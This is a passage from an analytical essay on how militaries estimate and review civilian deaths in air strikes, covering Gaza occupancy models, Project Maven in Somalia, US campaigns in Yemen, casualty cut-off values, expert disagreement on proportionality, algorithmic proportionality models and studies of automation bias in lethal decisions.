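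Israel might argue, according to Just Security, that nothing more precise was available in the first days of the war and that a rough estimate is better than none. That may be true of some strikes in October 2023. It is much less convincing as an account of standard practice, because Gaza is only about 40 kilometres long, drones cover it day and night, and the army can observe any building there within minutes. A few minutes of video could not have replaced an estimate, because it would have missed people who stayed indoors. But it might have shown signs that people were living in a house the tables listed as nearly empty, such as washing on the roof.

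The legal objection follows from the duty to take precautions. Just Security argues that the army breached this duty before strikes by not collecting information it could easily have obtained, and after them by ignoring warnings and not checking whether the model worked. It concedes that no treaty clearly requires a review after each attack. Marta Bo, the Asser Institute researcher who also analysed the Minab strike, told +972 Magazine that relying on imprecise statistics to estimate civilian harm could violate the duty.

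### What happens after the strike

Armed forces check the results of an attack in two ways. In a battle damage assessment, analysts compare images from before and after to judge what the weapon destroyed and whether the target can still function. They focus on the target and may never ask who else was in the building. A civilian casualty review usually begins when someone, such as a pilot, a journalist or a relative of the dead, reports harm. Staff check whether their own forces struck that place at that time, then examine video, intelligence and public reports to decide whether the claim meets a standard of proof.

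Deaths inside buildings are easy to miss in both procedures. Video shows only the roof and then the rubble, so people who stayed inside never appear, and a reviewer who relies on the same video will confirm the original estimate. Hospital records can also miss these deaths, because hospitals register only the bodies that someone brings in. Hazem Malaka told Kingsley's team that most of his dead relatives were missing from the official count because their bodies were still under the concrete. News of the strike took three days to emerge because the phone network was down.

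To correct its model, an army would compare predicted deaths with actual deaths. Suppose the model predicts 20 deaths over ten strikes and 100 people die. With a full count, the staff would multiply future estimates by five. But if reviewers can confirm only 15 deaths because the other bodies are under rubble, the model will appear slightly too pessimistic, and staff who adjust for this will multiply future estimates by 0.75, making them worse. Recording unreviewed strikes as having no casualties also pushes estimates down.

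In Gaza, 11 officers involved in choosing targets said the military rarely tried to count dead civilians, even when it reviewed a strike, so they had almost no way to tell how accurate the model was. +972 Magazine's sources knew of one school where the number of civilians killed was three times the number of people the military had believed were there. If the military had deliberately collected a handful of comparisons like that one, it would have discovered the problem within weeks.

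American reviews are more formal, but they depend heavily on which evidence the reviewers seek. In November 2025, US aircraft struck Jamaame in southern Somalia. A Guardian investigation, published in Spanish as elDiarioAR's *Asesinados al volver del colegio*, found that at least 12 civilians had died, eight of them children. US Africa Command confirmed strikes in the area but concluded that a preponderance of the evidence did not link them to civilian deaths, meaning it did not find a link more likely than not. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes*, a summary of Al Jazeera's reporting, notes that the command did not specify whether anyone had interviewed survivors, relatives or hospital staff. Ground fighting also took place in the town that week, so some uncertainty about who killed whom is justified.

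A review can also count civilian deaths correctly without leading to any change. In a Pentagon investigation published by The Intercept (2023), investigators acknowledged that a 2018 drone strike in Somalia had killed a woman and a child, but found that staff had followed standard procedures. When civilians die even though staff followed the procedures, an obvious next step is to examine the procedures themselves.

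### Estimates compared with outcomes

The US military has a detailed method for estimating collateral damage but has done little to check its estimates against real results. Defense Daily reported in January 2021 that a study for the Joint Staff had recommended such a check in 2010, and that a follow-on study repeated the recommendation in 2018. The second study found that nobody had ever calibrated the method with real-world data. It added that calibration could reveal both underestimates and overestimates, and that correcting the overestimates would give commanders more freedom to act.

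Larry Lewis, who worked on both studies, blamed this on nobody having the job or the budget to do it. He also described a consistent pattern of strikes on buildings killing civilians whom the approval process had not anticipated. By 2019 the US services had to use a program called DCiDE for these estimates, but the Pentagon had released nothing on how well it worked. When asked whether it was effective, Lewis said, "we don't really have an answer".

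The worst case in the article is an American air strike in Mosul, Iraq, on 17 March 2017. An aircraft bombed a building to kill two Islamic State snipers on its second floor. The bomb set off explosives that the group had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Pattern-of-life analysis had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside, but bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for the previous two days. Iraqi troops were within 65 metres of the snipers, so the staff skipped even an informal estimate. The investigating general found that the officer who approved the strike had not known that civilians were inside and would have refused if he had.

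A larger collection of such cases became public in December 2021, when The New York Times published an analysis of more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible. These files concern individual allegations, so they can't replace the calibration study that Lewis wanted, which would also need data on strikes that led to no allegations.

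Outside monitors usually count many more civilian deaths than the military does. Airwars, a London-based group, compiles local reports, social media posts and official statements. Its *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 civilian deaths from American operations there since 2007, while US forces have confirmed five. For the battle of Deir Ezzor in Syria, Airwars estimates at least 695 civilian deaths, but the United States admits fewer than 30. One of the admitted incidents had twice failed the military's credibility test, and officials reopened it only after extensive press coverage.

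The Nation's *Death From Above* describes similar findings from Somalia, where Amnesty International interviewed 142 survivors and found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes. At the time, Africa Command maintained that its strikes had killed no civilians. Monitors make mistakes as well. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* argues that Airwars sometimes attributes attacks to the United States that other forces may have carried out. Reattributing a few strikes could narrow the gap between five and 91, but probably would not close it.

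### Maven in Somalia

In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published an attempt to measure what happened to civilians when the US military began using AI in targeting. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, used December 2017 as the dividing line because the journalist Katrina Manson had established that Project Maven's image-recognition software reached an air base in Somalia that month. The table shows the two years on either side, using the counts summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Deaths per strike are calculated from the other figures.

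| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. That part of the result is uncertain, because the shares in the third row correspond to roughly 9 strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153. Even if the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in four.

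Maven may partly explain the number of strikes, since it was meant to find more targets faster. But any of several other changes in 2017 could have raised the toll without AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. Lower-ranking officers could approve attacks, and the military used more private contractors.

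A simple before-and-after comparison could isolate the software's effect only if everything else had stayed the same, including the rules, the enemy's habits, the kinds of target and how thoroughly monitors were watching. A better study would compare units that received the software at different times while working under the same rules, or match individual strikes that used it with similar ones that did not. The Pentagon has the records to do this, but outsiders don't, because, as *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes, the number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms remains classified.

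Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that introducing Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven caused the extra deaths, which a reader might infer from the headline.

The software could add to harm even when it works. During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the helicopter crews might never have noticed it without the software.

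### Two campaigns in Yemen

The United States bombed the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, in two campaigns. The first ran from December 2023 to January 2025 under President Biden, and the second from 15 March to 6 May 2025 under President Trump. The Costs of War Project at Brown University attributes five civilian deaths to the first campaign and 208 to the second. The Yemeni group Mwatana for Human Rights visited strike sites for the project's study.

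Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in the second campaign and 258 from all American strikes in Yemen between 2002 and March 2025, according to Middle East Eye. The total of 258 includes deaths from the 2024 strikes but does not list them separately. The Yemen Data Project counted 339 American strikes in the 53 days of the second campaign, more than in the year-long campaign before it. The Pentagon sent its own figures to Congress in the summer of 2026.

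| Source | Civilians killed, March to May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Pentagon | 153 |
| Costs of War Project | 208 |
| Airwars | at least 224 |
| Yemen Data Project | at least 238 |

These totals are closer together than those for Somalia or Deir Ezzor. The Pentagon's is the lowest partly because it covers only three strikes. The Associated Press' *U.S. airstrikes killed over 150 civilians in Yemen in 2025, Pentagon finds* (2026) reports that reviewers used intelligence, imagery and public reporting to conclude that these three had "more likely than not" harmed civilians. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) adds that the reviewers visited no sites and interviewed no one. Another fifteen assessments for Yemen were still pending. The Pentagon has acknowledged no civilian deaths from the 2024 strikes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

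No public record shows which strikes in either campaign used AI. If planners used similar software in both, as seems likely, it cannot explain why one campaign killed about forty times as many civilians as the other. The choice of targets explains much of the difference. A single attack on the fuel port of Ras Isa killed 80 people by the Pentagon's own count. Responsible Statecraft also lists strikes on a residential building and a migrant detention centre, and planners can expect people to be in a detention centre without using a sophisticated occupancy model.

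### The case that these tools can reduce harm

Statistical estimates can sometimes be much more accurate than conventional intelligence. Just Security describes how Allied mathematicians in the Second World War estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If the numbers start at 1, the highest among *k* captured tanks is *m*, and the captures are a random sample, a good estimate of the total is *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. Five tanks with a highest number of 60 would suggest a total of 71. The mathematicians estimated that Germany was making 246 tanks a month, while intelligence reports said 1,400, and German records later showed that the figure was 245.

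That method worked because the captured tanks were close to a random sample, whereas phones that still have power and a signal are not a random sample of the people in a besieged city. The example still supports the general idea. Just Security proposes a combined approach in which drones check the statistical estimate before a strike and counts made afterwards are used to correct the formula. Software could also recalculate occupancy minutes before the weapon is released and warn the staff when nobody has looked at the building for seven hours.

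Records of past attacks are also useful. Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism used Airwars' data to examine 884 American and coalition air operations between 2007 and May 2025. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that attacks at night caused the largest share of civilian casualties. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian protection, explained that a target is easier to find at home at night, when children and other relatives are there too. This does not show that each night strike is riskier for civilians, because forces may attack more often at night. But the finding fits the commander's reason for considering the midday strike on the rocket cell.

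There is little public evidence that AI has reduced civilian harm. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the reply contains no measurements. The checks that Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike have reportedly caught some anomalies, but nobody has published how many or how serious they were.

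The Mosul investigation probably supports the optimists more, even though the case did not involve AI. The approving officer would have refused the strike if he had known who was inside, so a better estimate could have saved more than 100 people. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* goes too far in arguing that improving these systems' accuracy will not reduce civilian harm, since the rest of the problem lies in military doctrine and strategy. Accuracy helps when the commander is willing to act on the estimate. In Gaza, where analysts and allies had already warned that the estimate was wrong, a more accurate model would have helped only if the army had chosen to use it.

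### The US civilian-harm programme since 2025

For a few years the Pentagon had a programme meant to supply the missing feedback. Its 2022 Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan set eleven objectives, covering areas including leadership, data management and training analysts to notice their own confirmation bias. It also required staffs to collect data after strikes and use it to improve later targeting decisions.

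Much of the staff has since been lost to the same cuts that left Central Command's team with one person before the Minab strike. Some reviews continue, as the Yemen figures show, but they are slow. The Pentagon's assessment of the April 2025 strikes reached Congress about sixteen months later, long after the campaign had ended. The same report acknowledged for the first time nine civilian deaths in Iraq and Somalia from 2018. Findings this late cannot help planners correct their estimates for the following week.

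Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm for Somalia in 2025. By 3 December 2026 it had acknowledged 106 airstrikes there that year, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026). Nobody outside the command can compare the forecasts for those strikes with what happened on the ground, and its own analysts can do so only if someone is still counting casualties.

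## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Suppose the staff in the rocket case gets a better count of the people in the apartment block. Nobody has fled, and several families have taken in relatives. The estimate for the night strike rises from 4 deaths to 10, with a range of 5 to 15, and the estimate for the midday strike is 3. The commander needs approval from a higher headquarters for any strike expected to kill more civilians than the casualty threshold of 8.

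The night strike therefore goes up the chain of command, and the midday strike does not. The threshold determines only who decides, not whether either strike is lawful or right. The range makes even that uncertain, because 5 is below the threshold and 15 is nearly twice the threshold, so the staff needs a rule about which figure to use. The staff also has a reason to lower the estimate, because assuming that a fifth of the residents will be out reduces the figure to 8 and keeps the decision at its own level.

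### What ten deaths leave open

The proportionality rule requires the commander to weigh the ten deaths against the military advantage, which has no agreed unit. Silencing a rocket cell and holding a bridge both count as advantages, but there is no common scale for comparing them with each other, let alone with residents' lives. The treaty counts only "concrete and direct" advantages, which excludes vague hopes such as breaking the enemy's will, but it doesn't specify how much a week without rockets is worth.

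Lawyers also disagree about what to count on both sides of the comparison. In *The Principle of Proportionality*, Geiss describes considerable controversy over how far attackers may treat the safety of their own troops as a military advantage. If they may, the night strike's advantage includes sparing soldiers the danger of the raid, as well as its effect on the enemy. As for harm, Adams (2017) argues that the law does not protect wounded fighters from incidental harm, so an injured rocket crew recovering in the block would not be counted.

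Whether civilian deaths are excessive depends on the military advantage expected from the strike as well as on their number. Ten deaths might not be excessive if an enemy cell is about to direct a barrage at a crowded town. If the cell will probably have left before the strike, even three might be excessive, because the strike would then gain little or nothing. A review threshold set between three and ten expected deaths would send the first strike to a higher headquarters but not the second.

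The duty to take precautions applies even when the expected civilian harm would not be excessive, and the choice of weapon can change that harm greatly. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Defense Daily that when Iraqi forces placed anti-aircraft missiles next to mosques, he had crews load 500-pound bombs filled with cement, which wreck what they hit without exploding. If a bomb like that would stop the rocket cell and kill one resident, a strike expected to kill three or ten would be unlawful.

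### How casualty thresholds began

The US military called its threshold the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Adams defines it as the maximum number of possible civilian and non-combatant casualties per strike that falls within a decision-maker's authority. The threshold governed who could approve a strike and was not a legal limit.

The idea goes back to 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan. Peter Gersten, then in charge of a drone operations cell, told Defense Daily that an armed Predator had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving a house in Kandahar. The general in command wanted to fire. A military lawyer in Florida, watching the same pictures, objected that the four people around Omar might be civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards but could not prove it, and Omar drove away.

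Several months later, Central Command held a conference to agree in advance on numerical limits for civilian harm. Gersten says the purpose was largely to stop lawyers and others from second-guessing commanders. Under a limit of six, the general could have fired without further argument, since there were four possible civilians beside Omar. Gersten is only one witness and has an obvious grievance, but if his account is right, the limits that many people now regard as a restraint were introduced partly to make strikes easier to approve.

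The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It later varied with the target. Gersten recalled a value of 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. For much of the Obama administration, it was zero for most targets. A US report on a strike in Hatra, Iraq, gave the standard as "NCV = 0" and found that the strike had violated it, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*.

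Politics and strategy also affected the number. Nick McDonell wrote in the Los Angeles Times (2017) that it varied by region for political reasons. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) linked greater tolerance for civilian deaths to a new plan for retaking Ramadi and putting pressure on Raqqa. The law on excessive harm had not changed that spring, so the looser limits can't have been a measure of what the law allowed.

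Gersten's later experience shows how little a threshold may do once an officer asks to exceed it. As a senior officer in the campaign against Islamic State in 2015 and 2016, Gersten sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, the head of Central Command, to ask for authority to risk 15 civilian lives. Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" and told Gersten to use his own judgment. But the record of calls leaves out the strikes that Gersten, or a more junior officer, decided were not worth waking a four-star general for, and those are the ones a threshold is most likely to have prevented.

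### The case for and against a fixed number

The Pentagon removed the cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018, with little public notice. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the military had not found them "either effective or useful". The instruction that replaced the old one is classified.

Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights, regretted the change. She called the number a "forcing mechanism", because without it nobody has to discuss what level of civilian harm is acceptable before a campaign starts. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, argued that aircrews and their commanders are so far from the people below that they need such a check. He also said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to fewer civilian deaths, though the article gives no figures. His claim is plausible, but a simple comparison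 of periods would have the same problem as the Maven figures for Somalia, since armies tend to loosen limits just as they begin fighting in cities.

Marc Garlasco, a military adviser at the Dutch organisation PAX, made a more damaging criticism than the Pentagon did. Like Larry Lewis, he complained that the Pentagon did not check its estimates against actual deaths. The threshold applies to the estimate, so if the true toll is usually three times as high, a limit of 30 lets a strike that will kill 90 people go ahead without further approval.

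Deptula objected most to the limit of zero. He said it went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. He added that if the law forbade every attack certain to kill civilians, fighters would surround themselves with civilians for protection. This is a good argument against a ban but a weaker one against a threshold, which only sends the decision to someone more senior. Referring the decision does take time, however. Gersten said that a full discussion of a target could take hours, and by then the cell in the rocket case might have left.

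In 2021, Garlasco thought that a wider programme of civilian harm mitigation, with trained teams, tracking and investigations, had made the cut-off value obsolete. The Pentagon has since cut most of the staff who did this work.

### The limits reported in Gaza

Israeli officers have described much higher limits. Sources for Yuval Abraham's 2024 report on Lavender said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times investigation led by Patrick Kingsley found that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. It reported that in earlier wars with Hamas, officers could sometimes risk killing up to five, and only rarely ten or more.

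The Israeli military rejected the first account. It told Abraham that it assesses the expected advantage and harm for each target individually, not by category, and does not strike when the harm would be excessive. It acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after the Hamas attack, but said that its forces had followed the law throughout.

The two sides disagree about how the number was used as well as how large it was. An officer allowed to risk 20 lives can still examine each strike and refuse one that would kill five for little gain. The sources described something closer to an acceptable toll set beforehand by the target's rank. EJIL:Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* explains that the proportionality rule requires weighing the harm expected from a specific attack, so a preset toll, even a low one, cannot replace that judgment. The American values for bin Laden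 and for low-level commanders also varied with the target, but they limited who could approve a strike.

A high limit also makes errors in the estimate less likely to come to light. When the limit is zero, a single resident on a balcony is enough to stop the strike or refer it to a higher authority. But if an occupancy model predicts two people in a house where 18 are sheltering, the error does not change who approves the attack under a limit of 20, because both numbers are below it.

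### The same cases, judged by different experts

If trained people agreed on how much civilian harm is excessive, an army could rely on their judgment instead of numerical limits. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019), in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime*, describe an experiment that tested whether they agree. The full study, *Unreliable protection* by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, appeared in an international law journal. It had 1,483 participants: 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

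Each participant read about two planned or past attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small airbase. The text stated that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage, so participants did not have to consider precautions. Those who accepted the target as legitimate could then allow the attack only if it endangered no civilians, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians died, name the highest number of civilian deaths they would accept, or decline to answer.

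Most academics and officers avoided the two extremes, as people who understand the rule should, while the public split fairly evenly among the three answers. But the experts who named a number gave quite different ones.

| Highest acceptable number of civilian deaths | Headquarters: median (middle half of answers) | Airbase: median (middle half of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
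| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| Public | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

If the attack on the airbase were expected to kill 60 civilians, at least half of these officers would forbid it and at least a quarter would allow it. The answers varied with nationality, but combat experience and academic discipline made no real difference. American academics and officers accepted more deaths than their foreign counterparts and disagreed more among themselves. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* calls the Israeli officers' lower tolerance for civilian deaths the most interesting result.

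Statman and colleagues also divided the spread of the middle half of answers by the median. They set their own cut-off for reliable judgments, a ratio of 1 or less, and no group met it for either target. Non-American academics came closest, with 1.15 for the headquarters. American officers were furthest away, with 5.43, which would be too high by almost any standard.

The experts did better in other respects. On average, academics and officers accepted more deaths for the more valuable target, while the public showed no reliable difference. Some participants first judged an attack that would kill 30 civilians. This figure influenced the later answers of the academics and the public, but the researchers found no such effect among officers. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who shows a commander an estimate, although a study with 234 officers could miss a small effect.

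Part of the disagreement may come from the task. Mordechai Kremnitzer, an emeritus law professor who replied to the study, pointed out that participants may have valued the headquarters differently as a military target before weighing any lives. Officers in a real command post would know which war they were in and what the headquarters controlled. The results also cover only participants who chose to give a number, with 361 answers for the headquarters and 328 for the airbase. Still, more detail could remove only disagreement about the facts, and some participants also disagree about whether an army may knowingly kill bystanders at all.

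Experts agree on extreme cases, and the treaty's drafters may have meant to forbid only those, so the researchers did not conclude that the rule is useless. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later philosophical article about the experiment, casts doubt on whether experts can offer practical guidance on the many cases in between. It turns instead to virtue ethics, which focuses on the character a decision expresses.

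Amichai Cohen, another law professor who replied, would focus on the procedure rather than the number. In Cohen's view, a commander should gather the intelligence that a reasonable commander would gather, plan to reduce the harm, warn civilians unless this would defeat the operation, leave the decision to whoever knows most about its effects, and investigate afterwards. Cohen observes that international criminal courts have issued few convictions for disproportionate attacks, all in cases where the attacker had also failed to take precautions.

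Kremnitzer prefers to clarify the comparison itself by expressing the advantage in lives saved wherever possible. Suppose rockets directed by the cell kill two townspeople a day. Tonight's strike saves ten people if the enemy needs five days to replace the cell, but only two if a new team takes over tomorrow. This at least shows the commander that the strike's value depends on how fast the enemy recovers, which intelligence staff can investigate. The law does not settle whether ten residents may die to save ten townspeople. Kremnitzer would answer no, because he wants a stricter rule under which the advantage must clearly outweigh the harm. He also suggests asking how much harm to our own civilians we would accept if the enemy attacked a comparable target.

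### Programs that calculate proportionality

Some researchers have tried to turn the judgment into a program. The simplest version is a ratio. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, treat an attack as proportionate if

expected incidental harm ÷ expected military advantage ≤ *p*

where *p* is the highest acceptable ratio. They designed the framework for an autonomous weapon, but note that a decision aid could use parts of it. One set of modules lists the possible attacks, predicts the results of each and gives the results scores for military advantage, civilian life and other values. To build the scoring module, human annotators would put numbers on many example results, and the program would learn to imitate them. A second set of modules applies the legal tests as explicit formulas that a person can read.

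In the rocket case, if the annotators' scores give the night strike an advantage of 0.8 and the midday strike 0.5, and the harm is the number of deaths, the ratios are 10 / 0.8 = 12.5 and 3 / 0.5 = 6. Only the midday strike is lawful if *p* is 10, but both are if *p* is 15. If other annotators give more weight to the risk that the cell will leave and score the midday strike at 0.2, its ratio rises to 15 and neither strike is lawful with *p* at 10, even though nobody has learned anything new about the block.

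The value judgments therefore lie in the annotators' scores and in *p*, and the law specifies neither. The framework's separate test for minimising harm also uses the ratio, selecting the option with the least harm per unit of advantage. An attack that kills four people for an advantage of 0.8 (a ratio of 5) would be chosen over one that kills three for 0.5 (a ratio of 6). That may be defensible, since the duty to reduce harm does not oblige a commander to give up most of the advantage. But the commander is supposed to decide whether the extra 0.3 is worth a fourth life, and the framework settles this by dividing harm by advantage. Kwik and colleagues say that verification is still to come, so their position paper has no test results.

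A second approach, in Maathuis and Scharringa's *Hybrid AI Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, uses a neuro-fuzzy model instead of a single ratio. The model combines verbal rules with a neural network. Its inputs are deaths, injuries, damage to civilian objects, military advantage and, in some versions, psychological harm. Under one of its rules, an attack is highly disproportionate if deaths are high, injuries are low, civilian objects are damaged and the military advantage is very low.

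In such a model, a death toll can be partly "high" and partly "low". Ten deaths might count as 0.7 high and 0.3 low. Suppose a simplified version has two rules. A high death toll for a low advantage scores 1 (disproportionate), and a low death toll for a high advantage scores 0. If the advantage is 0.4 low and 0.6 high, the first rule applies with a strength of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and the second with 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The result is 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or about 0.61, so the program classifies the strike as disproportionate. If ten deaths instead count as half high and half low, the result is 0.4 and the program classifies the same strike as proportionate. In the real model, training on examples sets the curves that assign these values, so the moral decision about when a death toll becomes "high" comes from whoever labelled the examples.

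Maathuis and Scharringa tested four versions.

| Output | Psychological harm included? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate or disproportionate | No | 72% |
| Proportionate or disproportionate | Yes | 64% |
| Proportionate, or one of three degrees of disproportionate | No | 61% |
| Proportionate, or one of three degrees of disproportionate | Yes | 68% |

They conclude that the first and last versions show potential. Accuracy here means agreement with the labels, and the paper does not explain where the labels came from. Their source matters a great deal because the experiment by Statman and colleagues suggests that American officers and non-American academics might well have labelled the same attacks differently. The paper also doesn't report how many of the examples were labelled disproportionate. If seven in ten were, a program that always answered "disproportionate" would score 70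 per cent. Nor does the paper report separately how often the program wrongly cleared an attack and how often it wrongly forbade one, although these errors harm very different people.

*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a human and an AI system that spend an hour planning how to suppress an enemy network without explosives, at the risk of cutting civilian fibre-optic connections. The team at first found a lawful balance between civilian harm and military advantage, but lost it when uncertainty was high. This happened partly because the model ties military advantage to how much authority the team has, so the calculated advantage fell below zero as authority fell. In reality, disabling a network is worth the same to an army whoever has permission to do it, so the result may reflect the model's equations more than the behaviour of human-machine teams.

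*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) presents a model for assessing attacks on an enemy's AI systems, such as malware that might also disrupt hospitals on the same computer network. The model organises the facts about the target and its civilian connections, then applies explicit rules. One rule requires measures to reduce the harm if the harm would be severe and its probability is at least 75 per cent. Because the rule is easy to understand, it is easy to see that it falls short of the law, which also requires feasible precautions against a 70 per cent chance of severe harm. The paper tests the model on only one invented case.

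### Whether to put the judgment in numbers

Taylor Woodcock, a legal scholar cited in *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), distinguishes systems that recommend from systems that inform. A recommending system would label the night strike proportionate. Woodcock considers such systems unfit to judge proportionality, however accurate they are, because they compare a case with patterns in past data instead of judging it on its own terms. They also reduce the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage, which share no common measure, to a statistic, and they have no grasp of what a human life is worth. An informing system, which might report how many people are in the block, can help, but it can still distort the decision if it is unreliable or biased, or if nobody can see how it reached its figure.

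This distinction explains why the neuro-fuzzy model is more troubling than a collateral damage estimate, but the way a screen displays an estimate can blur it. "Ten expected deaths" is information, but adding "threshold 8" and showing the number in red comes close to a recommendation, as does showing a green 3 beside the midday strike.

Dorsey, a specialist in international law, worries about relying on numbers even when a human makes the final decision. She regards cut-off values and casualty models as part of a long trend towards quantifying war, and expects AI's speed and scale to strengthen it. She fears that commanders will treat proportionality as a computation and stop exercising the humane and legal judgment it requires, so that an attack seems justified because the algorithm supports it. Dorsey accepts that the same tools can sometimes help to protect civilians. Her concern applies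 more to the reported practice in Gaza than to Gersten's, since he and Austin seem to have trusted their own judgment and treated the number as a formality.

The designers of these models, however, argue that explicit rules are easier to check than a commander's intuition. Maathuis and Cools stress that a reviewer could trace which probability and level of severity triggered a decision. Kwik and colleagues keep the legal tests separate from the neural networks for a similar reason. A program would also be more consistent than the 234 officers evidently were, because it would treat the same inputs the same way every time.

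This kind of consistency is worth less than it seems, because a limit can be consistent and still be wrong. When officers' limits for the same airbase run from 20 to 100, programming a system to always apply 50 doesn't make 50 right. If 50 is too high, it will be too high in every strike, whereas with many officers, at least some would refuse. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be," Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute.

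The argument about review is stronger. If an army had to publish its value of *p*, or the death toll that its model treats as "high", legislators and courts could object to it before anyone died. But the US instruction on collateral damage is classified, and outsiders learned of the reported Israeli limits from anonymous officers. The public cannot review a secret number, and the officers who use it may still wrongly feel that somebody has settled the moral question.

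Numbers suit the factual questions better than the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage. Before approving the strike, the commander could write a few sentences explaining what stopping the cell tonight would achieve, why that justifies ten expected deaths and possibly fifteen, and why neither a smaller weapon nor the raid would do. Another officer might still disagree with the conclusion, but a reviewer could check whether the cell was about to fire and whether anyone had asked for the smaller weapon.

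## How a machine's advice changes human moral judgment

The commander sees an estimate, a ranking and perhaps a colour code on the screen before writing down why ten expected deaths are or are not acceptable. Advice is supposed to change decisions, and a commander who drops the night strike after learning that the block is full has used the system well. Advice is dangerous when it changes a decision regardless of whether the advice is right, or when it changes how the commander weighs lives without adding any facts.

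### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows incorrect output. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, as may have happened when staff relied on Maven to flag stale intelligence before the Minab strike. In the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, a person chooses their own judgment over a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

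Trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little have both contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 involving the Patriot air defence system, which together killed three people. The system's automated tracking and identification failed, and established practice was to default to the automatic settings. The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Telling crews to be more suspicious of machines would have helped in the Patriot accidents but made the Vincennes crew's mistake more likely.

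### Random advice about whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how far people would follow a machine whose advice was worthless. Participants played drone operators over 12 destinations. At each one, they saw eight aerial pictures one after another for 0.65 seconds each, every picture marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again before either firing a missile or withdrawing.

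The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It did not analyse the pictures. It agreed with half of each person's answers and disagreed with the other half, regardless of which were correct. The researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction from a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously.

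| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 university students | 423 adults online |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Correct before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people whom the robot contradicted ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although the robot's agreement was no evidence that they were right.

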